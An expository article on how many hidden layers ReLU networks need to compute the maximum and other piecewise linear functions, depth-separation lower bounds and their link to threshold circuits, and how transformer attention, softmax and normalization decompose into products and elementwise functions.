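Each term needs only two hidden layers. For P₁, the first layer computes max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₁, x₃) and max(x₁, x₄), and the second takes the larger of max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂) and the sum of the other two. The second layer doesn't need to include x₃ + x₄ separately, because it never exceeds max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄).

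For the numbers (5, 1, 2, 3, 0), the P terms are 10, 6, 7 and 8, Q is 6, and the R terms are 7, 8, 6 and 6. The total is 37 − 27 = 10, which is twice the maximum. This holds for any five numbers. If x₁ is the largest, P₁ equals 2x₁, P₃ cancels R₁₃, P₄ cancels R₁₄, and the remaining four terms all equal Q and cancel. By symmetry, the same happens if x₂, x₃ or x₄ is the largest. If x₅ is the largest, all nine terms equal 2x₅, and since five are added and four subtracted, the total is 2x₅.

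The formula avoids both earlier obstacles because its terms change slope at places such as 2x₅ = x₁ + x₂, where no two of the numbers need be equal, and because solving for the maximum introduces a factor of ½, which is not an integer. Subtraction is also essential. According to Bakaev and colleagues, if a network's weights are restricted so that every neuron computes a convex function, some functions of four inputs need arbitrarily many layers.

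Deeper networks that reuse the formula can compute the maximum of n numbers in log₃(n − 2) + 1 hidden layers, rounded up. Bakaev and colleagues compare this to matrix multiplication, where Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, which gave a faster method for large matrices.

Ruess, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) soon used computers to extend the result in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, showing that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of 12 numbers exactly. They looked for a way to write the maximum as a weighted sum of terms, each the larger of two sums of pairwise maxima. Since the order of the inputs does not affect the maximum, they gave equal weight to terms that differ only in how the inputs are numbered. They then only had to check the sum for inputs in increasing order, where the larger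 of two inputs is the later one. This turned the search into a finite system of linear equations, which they solved with exact fractions.

In *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, Wang and Basu (2026) independently found formulas for the maximum of five to eight numbers. Their system for eight numbers had 21,953 equations and 193,623 unknowns, and their system for nine was too large for them to solve. At that point no one knew whether some fixed number of layers was enough for all n, although Ruess and colleagues conjectured that two were enough.

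*Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) proved this conjecture. Two hidden layers can represent the maximum of any number of inputs, and therefore every piecewise linear function. The table shows how many numbers each method can handle.

| Hidden layers | Tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | Ruess and colleagues | Brunck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
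| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 | any number |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 | any number |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 | any number |

The results for restricted weights still hold, and they show which fractions the new networks need. As Brunck and colleagues describe the bound by Averkov, Hojny and Merkert, a network needs at least log_p n hidden layers if the prime p divides none of its weights' denominators. Two hidden layers can then handle at most p² numbers. With integer weights, p can be 2 and the limit is 4, so the formula for five numbers needs halves. With halves alone, p can be 3 and the limit is 9, so the formulas for 10 to 12 numbers also need denominators divisible by 3. In general, a network with two hidden layers needs every prime smaller than √n to divide at least one of its weights' denominators.

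### Building a simplex from pyramids

The proof represents functions as shapes. Each polytope P has a function h_P(x), the largest value of the dot product p·x for any point p in P. This maximum always occurs at a corner, so the function for the triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is max(x₁, x₂, x₃). Similarly, the maximum of four numbers corresponds to a tetrahedron, and the maximum of n numbers to a simplex, which generalizes these shapes to n corners.

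Adding two functions corresponds to adding their polytopes, which means forming every sum of a point in one and a point in the other. Two segments in different directions add up to a parallelogram, and three can add up to a parallelepiped, a slanted box. Taking the maximum of two functions corresponds to forming the smallest convex shape that contains both polytopes.

The maximum of two linear functions corresponds to a segment, so the functions that one hidden layer can compute correspond to sums of segments and differences between such sums. Every sum of segments is symmetric about its center, and subtraction preserves this symmetry. The maximum of three numbers corresponds to a triangle, which has no such symmetry. This gives another proof that one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers.

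Two hidden layers can produce a pyramid over a parallelepiped. Its function has the form

max(c·x, max(a₁·x, b₁·x) + … + max(aₖ·x, bₖ·x)),

where c is the tip and the sum describes the base. The first hidden layer computes the inner maxima and the second computes the outer one. The task is to assemble a simplex from these pyramids.

Cutting a shape into pieces costs no extra layers. If a cut divides X into A and B, then

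h_X + h_{A∩B} = h_A + h_B,

where A∩B is the face that the two pieces share. For example, the segment from −1 to 1 has the function |x|. Cutting it at 0 gives pieces with the functions ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x), which add up to |x|, and the shared point contributes 0. Bakaev and colleagues found their formula by cutting a tetrahedron into four pyramids with rhombus-shaped bases and then joining each pyramid to a fifth corner.

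Brunck and colleagues use induction on n. Shapes of lower dimension than the simplex correspond to combinations of maxima of fewer numbers, and the induction has already provided networks with two hidden layers for these combinations. The proof can therefore ignore such shapes.

Their more concrete proof enlarges the simplex by a factor of n, moves its center to the origin, and cuts it wherever a coordinate changes sign. For n = 3, this divides a large triangle into three copies of the original triangle and three parallelograms. Each parallelogram is a sum of two segments, so it doesn't matter for the proof. In general, the pieces are n copies of the original simplex and sums of lower-dimensional simplices.

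The next step introduces a large family of pyramids, each with a plus or minus sign. Apart from points on boundaries, the signed number of pyramids covering a point is 0 outside the enlarged simplex. Inside it, the number is ±s!(n − 1 − s)!, where s is the number of positive coordinates, so it is constant on each piece. The signed pyramids can therefore replace the pieces, with each piece counted that many times. Only the n copies of the original simplex matter, and each counts (n − 1)! times, for a total of n!. Dividing by n! leaves one simplex built from pyramids, apart from lower-dimensional shapes.

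Brunck and colleagues also give an abstract proof, based on homological algebra, that constructs each simplex from its faces. AI models contributed to both proofs. For the concrete one, Claude Opus 5.5 worked through small cases, found patterns and proposed the constructions behind two central lemmas. With little human help, it also translated that proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

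The paper lists two concurrent proofs with similar constructions, one by Tallavarjula and Rastegar and one by Zimmermann. Zimmermann (2026) says *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* was inspired by the work of Brunck and colleagues. It simplifies their construction for the maximum into a "Caterpillar Net" that does not use recursion. Claude Code and Codex searched for this proof in Lean.

### The size of the two-layer networks

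For N numbers, Zimmermann's first hidden layer has N(N − 1)/2 + N + 1 neurons, which grows like N². The second layer's width is 2^O(N log N), so its exponent grows at most in proportion to N log N. The table compares the results of Zimmermann's exact formulas with a tournament that uses three neurons for each match and two to pass a number on.

| Numbers | First layer | Second layer | Tournament layers | Tournament neurons in total |
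|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 11 | 314 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 16 | 9,702 | 3 | 16 |
| 8 | 37 | about 497 million | 3 | 21 |

These widths come from one construction, and smaller networks can exist. The formula by Bakaev and colleagues for five numbers needs at most 27 neurons in its second layer, three for each of its nine terms. Zimmermann gives no lower bound on the width of the second layer that grows with N. The Caterpillar Net is mainly a proof that the weights exist, since calculating them by Zimmermann's rule is impractical for large N.

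Other piecewise linear functions can take still more neurons, because each may require many maxima. For a function of d inputs with p different affine pieces, the best bound that Bakaev and colleagues cite on the number of maxima grows like p^(d+1). So hidden layers beyond the second don't let ReLU networks represent any new functions, but they can make the networks for some functions far smaller.

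### Choosing the elementwise functions freely

ReLU networks cannot equal x² because their only nonlinear function is ReLU. If we may choose the one-variable functions to suit the target, sums and one-variable functions are enough to represent every continuous function exactly. Kolmogorov proved this in 1957, building on work by Arnold. For two inputs between 0 and 1, the theorem gives

f(x, y) = g₁(a₁(x) + b₁(y)) + … + g₅(a₅(x) + b₅(y)),

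where all fifteen functions on the right are continuous functions of one variable. With n inputs, there are 2n + 1 terms. The inner functions a and b are the same for every f, and only the outer functions g change.

Some functions need fewer terms. The product of two positive numbers needs only one, since xy = exp(ln x + ln y). Universal approximation keeps the activation function simple and adds neurons as needed. Kolmogorov's theorem instead keeps the number of terms fixed by moving the complexity of f into the one-variable functions, which can be as irregular as necessary. The theorem's inner functions cannot all be smooth, even if f is. Girosi and Poggio argued in 1989 that this makes the theorem irrelevant to networks that learn.

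Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, borrow the form of the theorem but use functions that are easier to learn. Each connection between a coordinate and one in the next layer has its own one-variable function, usually a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, and training adjusts its shape. The networks can have any number of layers and any widths, so they need not follow the theorem's exact formula. A layer still consists of linear and elementwise steps: it copies each input once for every output, applies a separate function to each copy and adds the results for each output. If the learned functions are piecewise linear, each is a combination of ReLUs, and the whole network is a ReLU network.

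## What extra layers save

Two hidden layers are enough to represent every piecewise linear function, but they may need an enormous number of neurons. Mathematicians have proved that, for some functions, removing a single layer makes the necessary width grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Folding an interval into a sawtooth

The simplest example has one input. The tent map T rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Between 0 and 1, two ReLUs compute it:

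T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

Applying T to its own output gives two tents. As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces one complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, and T(T(x)) traces a second. A third application gives four tents, with peaks at ⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞. The three applications take x = 0.3 to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4.

Each application takes one hidden layer with two neurons and doubles the number of pieces. In a network with only one hidden layer, each neuron adds at most one breakpoint, so a function with 2ⁿ pieces needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 neurons.

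| Applications of T | Pieces | Steepest slope | Neurons with one layer per application | Neurons in a single hidden layer (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 20 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 1,048,575 |

This changes little with other piecewise linear activation functions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) shows how K − 1 ReLUs and an affine term can replace a neuron whose activation function has K pieces.

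L hidden layers of width w give at most (w + 1)^L pieces. At intermediate depths, the sawtooth with about a million pieces therefore needs a width of at least 1,023 with two hidden layers, 31 with four and 3 with ten.

The saving is this large only because the sawtooth repeats itself. A network with L layers of width N has about N²L weights, so it cannot match arbitrary values at many more points than that. *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) shows that networks of roughly this size can match about N²L arbitrary values, within limits on the values' size and spacing. With two hidden layers, the first layer makes about N breakpoints, and each neuron in the second adds another breakpoint wherever its weighted sum crosses zero.

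A network with far fewer pieces than the sawtooth cannot approximate it closely. The sawtooth crosses the height ½ once on each piece, which creates triangles alternately above and below that height. The network also crosses ½ at most once per piece, so it stays on the same side for long runs of triangles and is on the opposite side from about half of them. The sawtooth is ¼ away from ½ on average, so the network's average error is at least about ⅛.

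Telgarsky used this idea to prove a general theorem in 2016, which *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) restates. For every k, a fixed-width network with about k³ layers can compute some function of one variable that networks with about k layers cannot approximate without on the order of 2ᵏ neurons. A network with k layers and fewer than 2ᵏ neurons has at most about 2^(k²) pieces, while k³ applications of T produce 2^(k³).

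Sawtooths are also useful for approximating smooth functions. Between 0 and 1,

x² = x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − T(T(T(x)))/64 − …

Stopping after n applications of T leaves an error of at most 1/4^(n+1), so nine hidden layers with at most three neurons each (two for T and one for the running total) approximate x² to within a millionth. A single hidden layer needs more than 350 neurons for the same accuracy. Safran credits Yarotsky, Liang and Srikant, and others with results of this kind for smooth functions in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026).

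### One more layer at every depth

Telgarsky's theorem compares shallow networks with much deeper ones, while Eldan and Shamir, also in 2016, compared one hidden layer with two. They found a function that a network with two hidden layers of moderate width can approximate, but that a network with one hidden layer can approximate only if its width is exponential in the input dimension. The function depends almost entirely on the distance from the origin, and oscillates as that distance grows. With two hidden layers, the first can approximate the sum of the squared coordinates and the second can apply a one-variable function to that sum. With one hidden layer, each neuron's output varies along only one direction in the input space, and there are exponentially many directions to cover.

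For the next decade, no one proved an exponential gap between two fixed depths when the shallower network had more than one hidden layer. In August 2026, Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved one for every depth. For any d ≥ 2 inputs and any L ≥ 1, there is a piecewise linear function with values between 0 and 1, and a probability distribution over its inputs, such that:

- A network with L + 1 hidden layers computes the function exactly with a width of at most C·d⁴, where C is a constant that does not depend on d or L.
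- Every network with L hidden layers and a width of at most 2ᵈ/(2dL) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24, whatever its weights.

Always answering ½ gives an error of 1/12, and the shallower network can at best halve that. With 100 inputs and L = 2, its error stays above this limit unless its width exceeds about 3 × 10²⁷, while the deeper network needs a width of at most C times 100 million. With only 20 inputs, the theorem rules out widths up to about 13,000, which is less than d⁴ = 160,000, so it doesn't show that the extra layer saves anything.

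The proof begins with the function ReLU(1 − |x₁|) on a cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. A network with no hidden layers is affine, so its error on this function is at least 1/12. Each step then adds a new first layer that makes 2ᵈ small copies of the previous function, one near each corner of a cube.

Ordinary folding would also make 2ᵈ copies, but they would line up, so a single hyperplane could cut through half of them. Safran therefore moves each corner slightly so that no hyperplane contains more than d corners, and makes the copies small enough that no hyperplane touches more than d of them. This takes a layer of width of order d⁴.

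Now consider a shallower network with w neurons in its first layer. Their hyperplanes touch at most wd of the 2ᵈ copies. On any other copy, none of these neurons switches on or off, so the first layer is affine there and merges with the next. This leaves a network with one hidden layer fewer to approximate the previous function. Repeating the argument L times gives an error of at least

(1/12)·(1 − wd/2ᵈ)^L,

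which is at least 1/24 for the widths in the theorem.

Each step shrinks the copies by a factor of 2 to a power of order d³, which makes the function exponentially steep. Safran then stretches the input space until the slope is at most 1 everywhere. This puts every input that counts toward the error at an exponential distance from the origin, at least 2^(cLd³) for some constant c. Rescaling can move the exponential factor among the distance, the slope and the required accuracy, but cannot remove it.

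Such results depend heavily on how the inputs are distributed. Safran reports that Hsu and colleagues proved that one hidden layer of polynomial width (at most some fixed power of d) can approximate any function with bounded slope to any fixed accuracy, if the inputs are spread evenly over the cube from −1 to 1. Eldan and Shamir used a distribution whose inputs can lie arbitrarily far from the origin, although nearly all of them lie within a polynomial distance of it.

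### The link to threshold circuits

If Safran could reduce the exponential distance to a polynomial one, the theorem would settle old questions about threshold circuits. These are networks of perceptrons with inputs of 0 or 1, in which each gate outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. For each depth, complexity theorists would like to find an explicit function that requires a circuit of exponential size at that depth but only a small circuit with one more layer.

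Researchers have proved exponential lower bounds for circuits with one hidden layer only when the weights in at least one layer are small whole numbers. For arbitrary weights, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, proved the first bound that grows faster than n^2, where n is the number of inputs. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) gives their bound as about n^2.5. For two hidden layers, no one has proved a bound that grows faster than every polynomial, even for small weights.

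ReLU networks are at least as powerful as these circuits. If a gate has whole-number weights, its weighted sum minus the threshold is a whole number z. Two ReLUs can replace the gate, because ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) equals 1 if z ≥ 0 and 0 if z ≤ −1. Conversely, if the inputs are not too large and the function is regular enough, a threshold circuit can do a ReLU network's arithmetic on inputs rounded to short binary numbers. If a small shallow circuit could always replace a deeper one, a small shallow ReLU network could copy it. A function that is hard for shallow ReLU networks therefore leads to one that is hard for shallow circuits.

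Vardi and Shamir made this connection precise. Under their conditions, an exponential gap between ReLU networks with L ≥ 3 hidden layers and those with some larger fixed number implies a similar gap for threshold circuits with L − 2 hidden layers. A result for L = 3 would settle the question about one hidden layer with arbitrary weights, and L = 4 would settle the question about two. Safran's theorem meets every condition except the one requiring nearly all inputs to lie within a polynomial distance of the origin.

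From L = 5, there is another obstacle to proving lower bounds. Many lower-bound proofs use an easily checked property that most functions have but no function with a small circuit has. Razborov and Rudich showed that such a property would distinguish random functions from pseudorandom ones, which have small circuits but are supposed to be indistinguishable from random functions in practice. Threshold circuits with three hidden layers can probably compute pseudorandom functions, so this kind of proof should fail for them.

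Safran suggests looking first for a gap between two and three hidden layers at polynomial distances, because finding one would have no known consequences for threshold circuits.

### Computing the maximum and products exactly

Lower bounds can be easier to prove if the network has to compute the function exactly. In a January 2026 paper, Safran proved that a network with two hidden layers needs a width of about d²/8 to compute the maximum of d numbers. For 100 numbers, the wider layer needs at least 1,224 neurons. A tournament for 100 numbers has seven hidden layers, but the widest has only 150 neurons.

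The proof works by finding three inputs for which the first layer is of no use. After a step that removes the biases and at most doubles the width, every first-layer neuron has nonzero weights on at least two inputs. For each neuron, we cross out one pair of such inputs. If the layer is too narrow, a theorem from graph theory guarantees three inputs with none of their three pairs crossed out, so every neuron must have a nonzero weight on some other input. We can then make the other inputs so negative that they alone determine which neurons are on. This makes the first layer affine in the three inputs, so the one remaining hidden layer would have to compute their maximum, which is impossible.

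The same argument extends to more layers by finding larger groups of inputs and removing one layer at a time. The resulting bound is of order d^(4/3) for three hidden layers and d^(8/7) for four. It applies only to very long lists, with at least 65,536 numbers for three hidden layers. It establishes only polynomial savings from depth, which are far smaller than those in Safran's August theorem.

Approximating the maximum is easier than computing it exactly with currently known networks. Safran cites earlier work showing that two hidden layers with width of order d² can make the average error as small as we like if the weights can grow.

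Krishnan and Mossel studied exact computation for inputs that are all 0 or 1. One of their functions multiplies the square roots of the primes selected by the inputs. For two inputs, its four values are 1, √2, √3 and √6. A deep network computes this one factor at a time. If a is the product so far and x decides whether to include √p, the next product is

ReLU(a − Mx) + ReLU(a√p − M(1 − x)),

where M is a large constant. When x = 0, only the first term can be positive, and it equals a. When x = 1, only the second can be, and it equals a√p. The whole product takes n hidden layers with two ReLUs each, if each input enters at the step that needs it.

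Shallow networks have too few paths to compute this function unless they are very wide. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over paths, and since the inputs are 0 or 1, each path contributes either the product of its weights or nothing. Every output is therefore a sum of numbers from the same fixed set, which has one number per path. But the 2ⁿ values of the function are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that none is a sum of rational multiples of the others. The network therefore needs at least 2ⁿ paths, so with L hidden layers of width w, w^(L+1) must be at least of order 2ⁿ. With 100 inputs and two hidden layers, w must be at least of order 10 billion.

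This bound depends on getting infinitely many digits right. Krishnan and Mossel point out that a threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can compute the first N binary digits, because logarithms turn the product into a sum. They also show that a similar bound for networks with outputs of 0 or 1 and weights of limited precision would imply new lower bounds for threshold circuits.

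### Two hidden layers can be enough and still be too wide

In August 2026, Safran called it an open question whether two hidden layers can represent every piecewise linear function. Brunck and colleagues proved in October that they can. Their result is compatible with Safran's lower bounds because it doesn't limit the network's width.

Another theorem in Safran's August paper shows that using one fewer layer can require exponential width, even without any exponential distance or slope. For every d ≥ 3, there is a piecewise linear function on the cube [−1, 1]^d whose slope is at most 2√d. Three hidden layers can compute it exactly with widths of at most C·d⁴, 2d and 1, where C is a constant. With two hidden layers, the first needs at least 2^(d−1)/d neurons. A theorem by Brunck and colleagues guarantees that a two-layer network for this function exists, but for 50 inputs its first layer must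 have more than 11 trillion neurons.

The function is a slightly distorted version of ReLU(1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|). It has 2^(d−1) special points around which no network with one hidden layer can match it, however small the neighborhood. If no first-layer neuron switched at such a point, the first layer would be affine nearby, and the second layer alone would have to match the function. So each special point must lie on a hyperplane where some first-layer neuron switches. The distortion ensures that each hyperplane passes through at most d of these points.

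The width that two hidden layers need to compute the maximum of N numbers is less clear. Zimmermann estimates that the recursive construction by Brunck and colleagues gives a second layer of width 2^Θ(N²), where the exponent grows like N². Even the narrower Caterpillar Net has a width far above the lower bound of about N²/8. A shallow network for the maximum also needs precise weights. Brunck and colleagues note that the weights take at least about √N binary digits, because certain primes must divide their denominators, and prove that a polynomial number of digits is enough.

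### From hard functions to trained networks

Telgarsky and Safran designed their functions to be difficult for shallow networks, and their proofs don't show that recognizing images or predicting text requires similar functions. Safran notes that researchers often consider functions with exponentially steep slopes to be pathological learning problems. The maximum is a more natural function, but the proven advantage of depth for computing it is only polynomial.

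Even if a task has a compact deep solution, training might not find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats what a network can represent and what training finds as separate questions. The two seem to differ for sawtooth-like functions. Safran cites evidence that highly oscillating representations are hard to learn. Similarly, networks in experiments by Qi and colleagues needed far more neurons to learn a function with many pieces than to represent one.

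## How a transformer layer breaks down into products and elementwise functions

A multilayer perceptron takes in a single vector, while a transformer takes in a sequence of vectors, one for each position in a text. The transformer's layers also multiply together numbers that depend on the input. Most steps in a layer are linear maps, products or elementwise functions. We can write the exceptions, softmax and normalization, exactly as short combinations of sums, products and elementwise functions.

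### The residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, we can represent each token as a vector of 50,000 coordinates, with a 1 in the token's place and 0s elsewhere. The embedding is a linear map because it multiplies this vector by a matrix W_E, which picks out one column of the matrix. Many models then add a fixed vector for each position, which gives later layers information about word order.

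Each layer adds its output to the vector at every position instead of replacing that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at each position into a score for each possible next token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

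The final value of the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers. If we ignore normalization, the scores are therefore also a sum, with one term for the embedding and one for each layer's output. The embedding's term uses the matrix W_U·W_E and depends only on the current token. For example, it can raise the score of "Obama" when the current token is "Barack".

Addition also connects layers that are far apart. If one layer writes to the stream with a matrix A and a later layer reads from it with a matrix B, the product BA describes how the earlier layer's output affects the later layer. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights.

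Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a perceptron then works on each position separately.

### An attention head on two positions

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector xᵢ at position i by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kᵢ = W_K xᵢ, vᵢ = W_V xᵢ.

The score between positions i and j is a dot product, divided by the square root of m, the number of coordinates in a query:

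sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √m.

Softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights are row i of the attention pattern:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)).

The head then takes a weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream:

xᵢ + W_O(aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢₙvₙ).

A model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens, so position i gives no weight to the positions after it. Lai, Lim and Liu (2024) define this masking in *Attention is a Smoothed Cubic Spline* by setting the scores of later positions to −∞, which makes their exponentials 0. They also note that implementations can add biases to the query, key and value maps, which makes these maps affine.

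Take two positions with x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (1, 1), and these matrices:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| W_K | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| W_V | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| W_O | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |

They give the following queries, keys and values:

| Position | x | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |

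At position 2, the dot products of the query with the two keys are 2 and 1. Dividing by √2 gives scores of 1.41 and 0.71, whose exponentials are 4.11 and 2.03. Their sum is 6.14, so the weights are 0.67 and 0.33. The weighted sum of the values is 0.67·(2, 0) + 0.33·(3, 1) = (2.33, 0.33), and multiplying this by W_O gives (2.33, 2.00). Adding that to x₂ gives (3.33, 3.00).

Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever the score. The head's output at position 1 is W_O(2, 0) = (2, 2), and the residual stream becomes (3, 2).

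### Where to look and what to copy

The query and key matrices affect the result only through the scores, and

qᵢ·kⱼ = xᵢ·(W_QK xⱼ), where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K.

The query and key matrices affect a head's attention scores only through their product, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, where the superscript T means that rows and columns change places. The value and output matrices likewise affect the head's output only through their product, W_OV = W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues therefore split a head into two parts. W_QK determines which positions the head attends to, and W_OV determines what it copies from them.

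In the example, W_QK has rows (1, −1) and (1, 0), and W_OV has rows (2, 1) and (2, 0). W_OV maps x₁ to (2, 2) and x₂ to (3, 2), so the output at position 2 is 0.67·(2, 2) + 0.33·(3, 2) = (2.33, 2.00), as before.

These products are convenient for analysis but inefficient to compute. If the stream has 4,096 dimensions and the head has 64, W_QK has almost 17 million entries, while W_Q and W_K have about 524,000 together. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024) emphasizes that the combined matrices have low rank, so a head can read from and write to only a small, fixed set of directions in the stream.

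The split also limits what one head can do. In models with a single attention layer and no perceptron, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attended from the current word to an earlier one and raised the scores of related words. Such a head can raise "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". But although its attention depends on both the earlier word and the current one, which words it raises depends only on the earlier word. The same head must therefore also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". The researchers often found such errors. They also estimated that 10 of the 12 heads in one such model mainly copied, meaning that they raised the scores of the tokens they attended to.

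An attention layer is usually described as joining the weighted sums from all the heads into one long vector and multiplying it by one large matrix. If we cut this matrix into blocks, one per head, we get the same result by multiplying each head's weighted sum by its own block and adding the products. The outputs of the heads in a layer are therefore added together, just as the outputs of the layers are.

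### The cubic polynomial inside a head

Suppose that we leave out the softmax and use the scores themselves as weights. The output at position i is then, apart from the constant factor 1/√m,

(xᵢ·W_QK x₁) W_OV x₁ + … + (xᵢ·W_QK xₙ) W_OV xₙ.

Each term multiplies three quantities that depend linearly on the input. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, so the head is a cubic polynomial in that sequence. If they came from three separate sequences, the head would be multilinear, meaning linear in each sequence when the other two are fixed.

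At position 2, the dot products are 2 and 1, so the output is 2·(2, 2) + 1·(3, 2) = (7, 6). If we double both input vectors, the dot products become 8 and 4 and the copied vectors become (4, 4) and (6, 4), so the output becomes (56, 48), eight times as large. Stacking L layers of such heads gives a polynomial of degree up to 3ᴸ.

With softmax, doubling the inputs has a different effect. The scores become four times as large, and the weights at position 2 change from 0.67 and 0.33 to 0.94 and 0.06. The output goes from (2.33, 2.00) to (4.11, 4.00), so its first coordinate slightly less than doubles.

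Apart from softmax, the head only multiplies and adds. If we replace softmax with ReLU, the head becomes a piecewise cubic polynomial, which Lai and colleagues call a cubic spline. If we record the attention pattern for one input and hold it fixed, the head becomes linear.

### Normalization and the perceptron

Most current models normalize the stream before each attention layer and each perceptron read it. (The example above skipped the normalization before attention to keep the numbers simple.) LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

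LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ(xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ.

Here, σ² is the variance of the coordinates, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and training sets the gains γᵢ and shifts βᵢ. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the shifts:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε).

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), all modern language models use RMSNorm, including the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, notes that in wide networks, if one coordinate is much larger than the rest, its normalized value approaches √d, where d is the number of coordinates. For 4,096 coordinates, this limit is 64. Several of the K2-Horizon models therefore split the coordinates into groups and normalize each group separately, which made training more stable.

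Much of LayerNorm is linear or affine. Subtracting the mean is multiplication by a fixed matrix, so apart from the shifts, LayerNorm is a linear map followed by RMSNorm. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses this fact and shows how to absorb the gains and shifts into the next layer's weights. The only nonlinear step is dividing by the size of the vector. Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their formulas because it merges into nearby weights "up to a variable scaling". That scaling is the division, so their formulas omit the nonlinear step.

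At position 2, the stream now holds (3.33, 3.00). The mean of the squares is 10.05 and its square root is 3.17, so RMSNorm with gains of 1 gives (1.05, 0.95).

The perceptron has one hidden layer, often four times as wide as the stream, and applies the same weights at every position. Suppose it has a single neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with output weights (2, −1). The neuron's value is 1.00, so the perceptron adds (1.99, −1.00) to the stream, which leaves the layer as (5.32, 2.00).

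### Softmax and normalization as composites

| Step | Formula | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | W_E times the token's vector | linear |
| Queries, keys and values | W_Q x, W_K x, W_V x | linear |
| Scores | qᵢ·kⱼ / √m | bilinear |
| Attention pattern | softmax of the scores | neither multilinear nor elementwise |
| Weighted sum | aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢₙvₙ | bilinear |
| Output map and addition | xᵢ + W_O(…) | linear |
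| Normalization | x divided by its size | neither multilinear nor elementwise |
| Hidden layer of the perceptron | φ(Wx + b) | affine, then elementwise |
| Output of the perceptron | Vh + c | affine |

Some of a transformer's nonlinear steps are not elementwise functions. The attention scores and the weighted sum of values are products, and each output of softmax or normalization depends on many inputs. For example, RMSNorm maps (3, 3) to (1, 1) but (3, 1) to about (1.34, 0.45), so the first output changes even though the first input does not.

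A weaker version of the claim is true. Softmax is a sequence of four simple steps, shown here for the scores at position 2:

1. An elementwise exponential turns 1.41 and 0.71 into 4.11 and 2.03.
2. A linear map adds them to get 6.14.
3. An elementwise reciprocal turns the sum into 0.163.
4. Two products give the weights, 0.67 and 0.33.

RMSNorm breaks down in much the same way. Squaring each coordinate of (3.33, 3.00) gives 11.09 and 9.00, and a linear map takes their mean, 10.05. An elementwise inverse square root then gives 0.316, and multiplying each original coordinate by this gives 1.05 and 0.95. These decompositions are exact. The inputs to the reciprocal and the inverse square root are never zero, because exponentials and ε are positive.

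*MIVE* (2026) breaks softmax, LayerNorm and RMSNorm down into primitive operations so that one piece of hardware can compute all three.

We can also eliminate the products, again with elementwise squares. The identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

needs only two squares, one fewer than the earlier formula for multiplication. Softmax does not even need this formula, because it equals exp(sᵢ − ln(exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))). Liu, Ullah and Kumar (2026), in *LENS*, start from this version, which consists of an exponential, a sum, a logarithm, a subtraction and another exponential.

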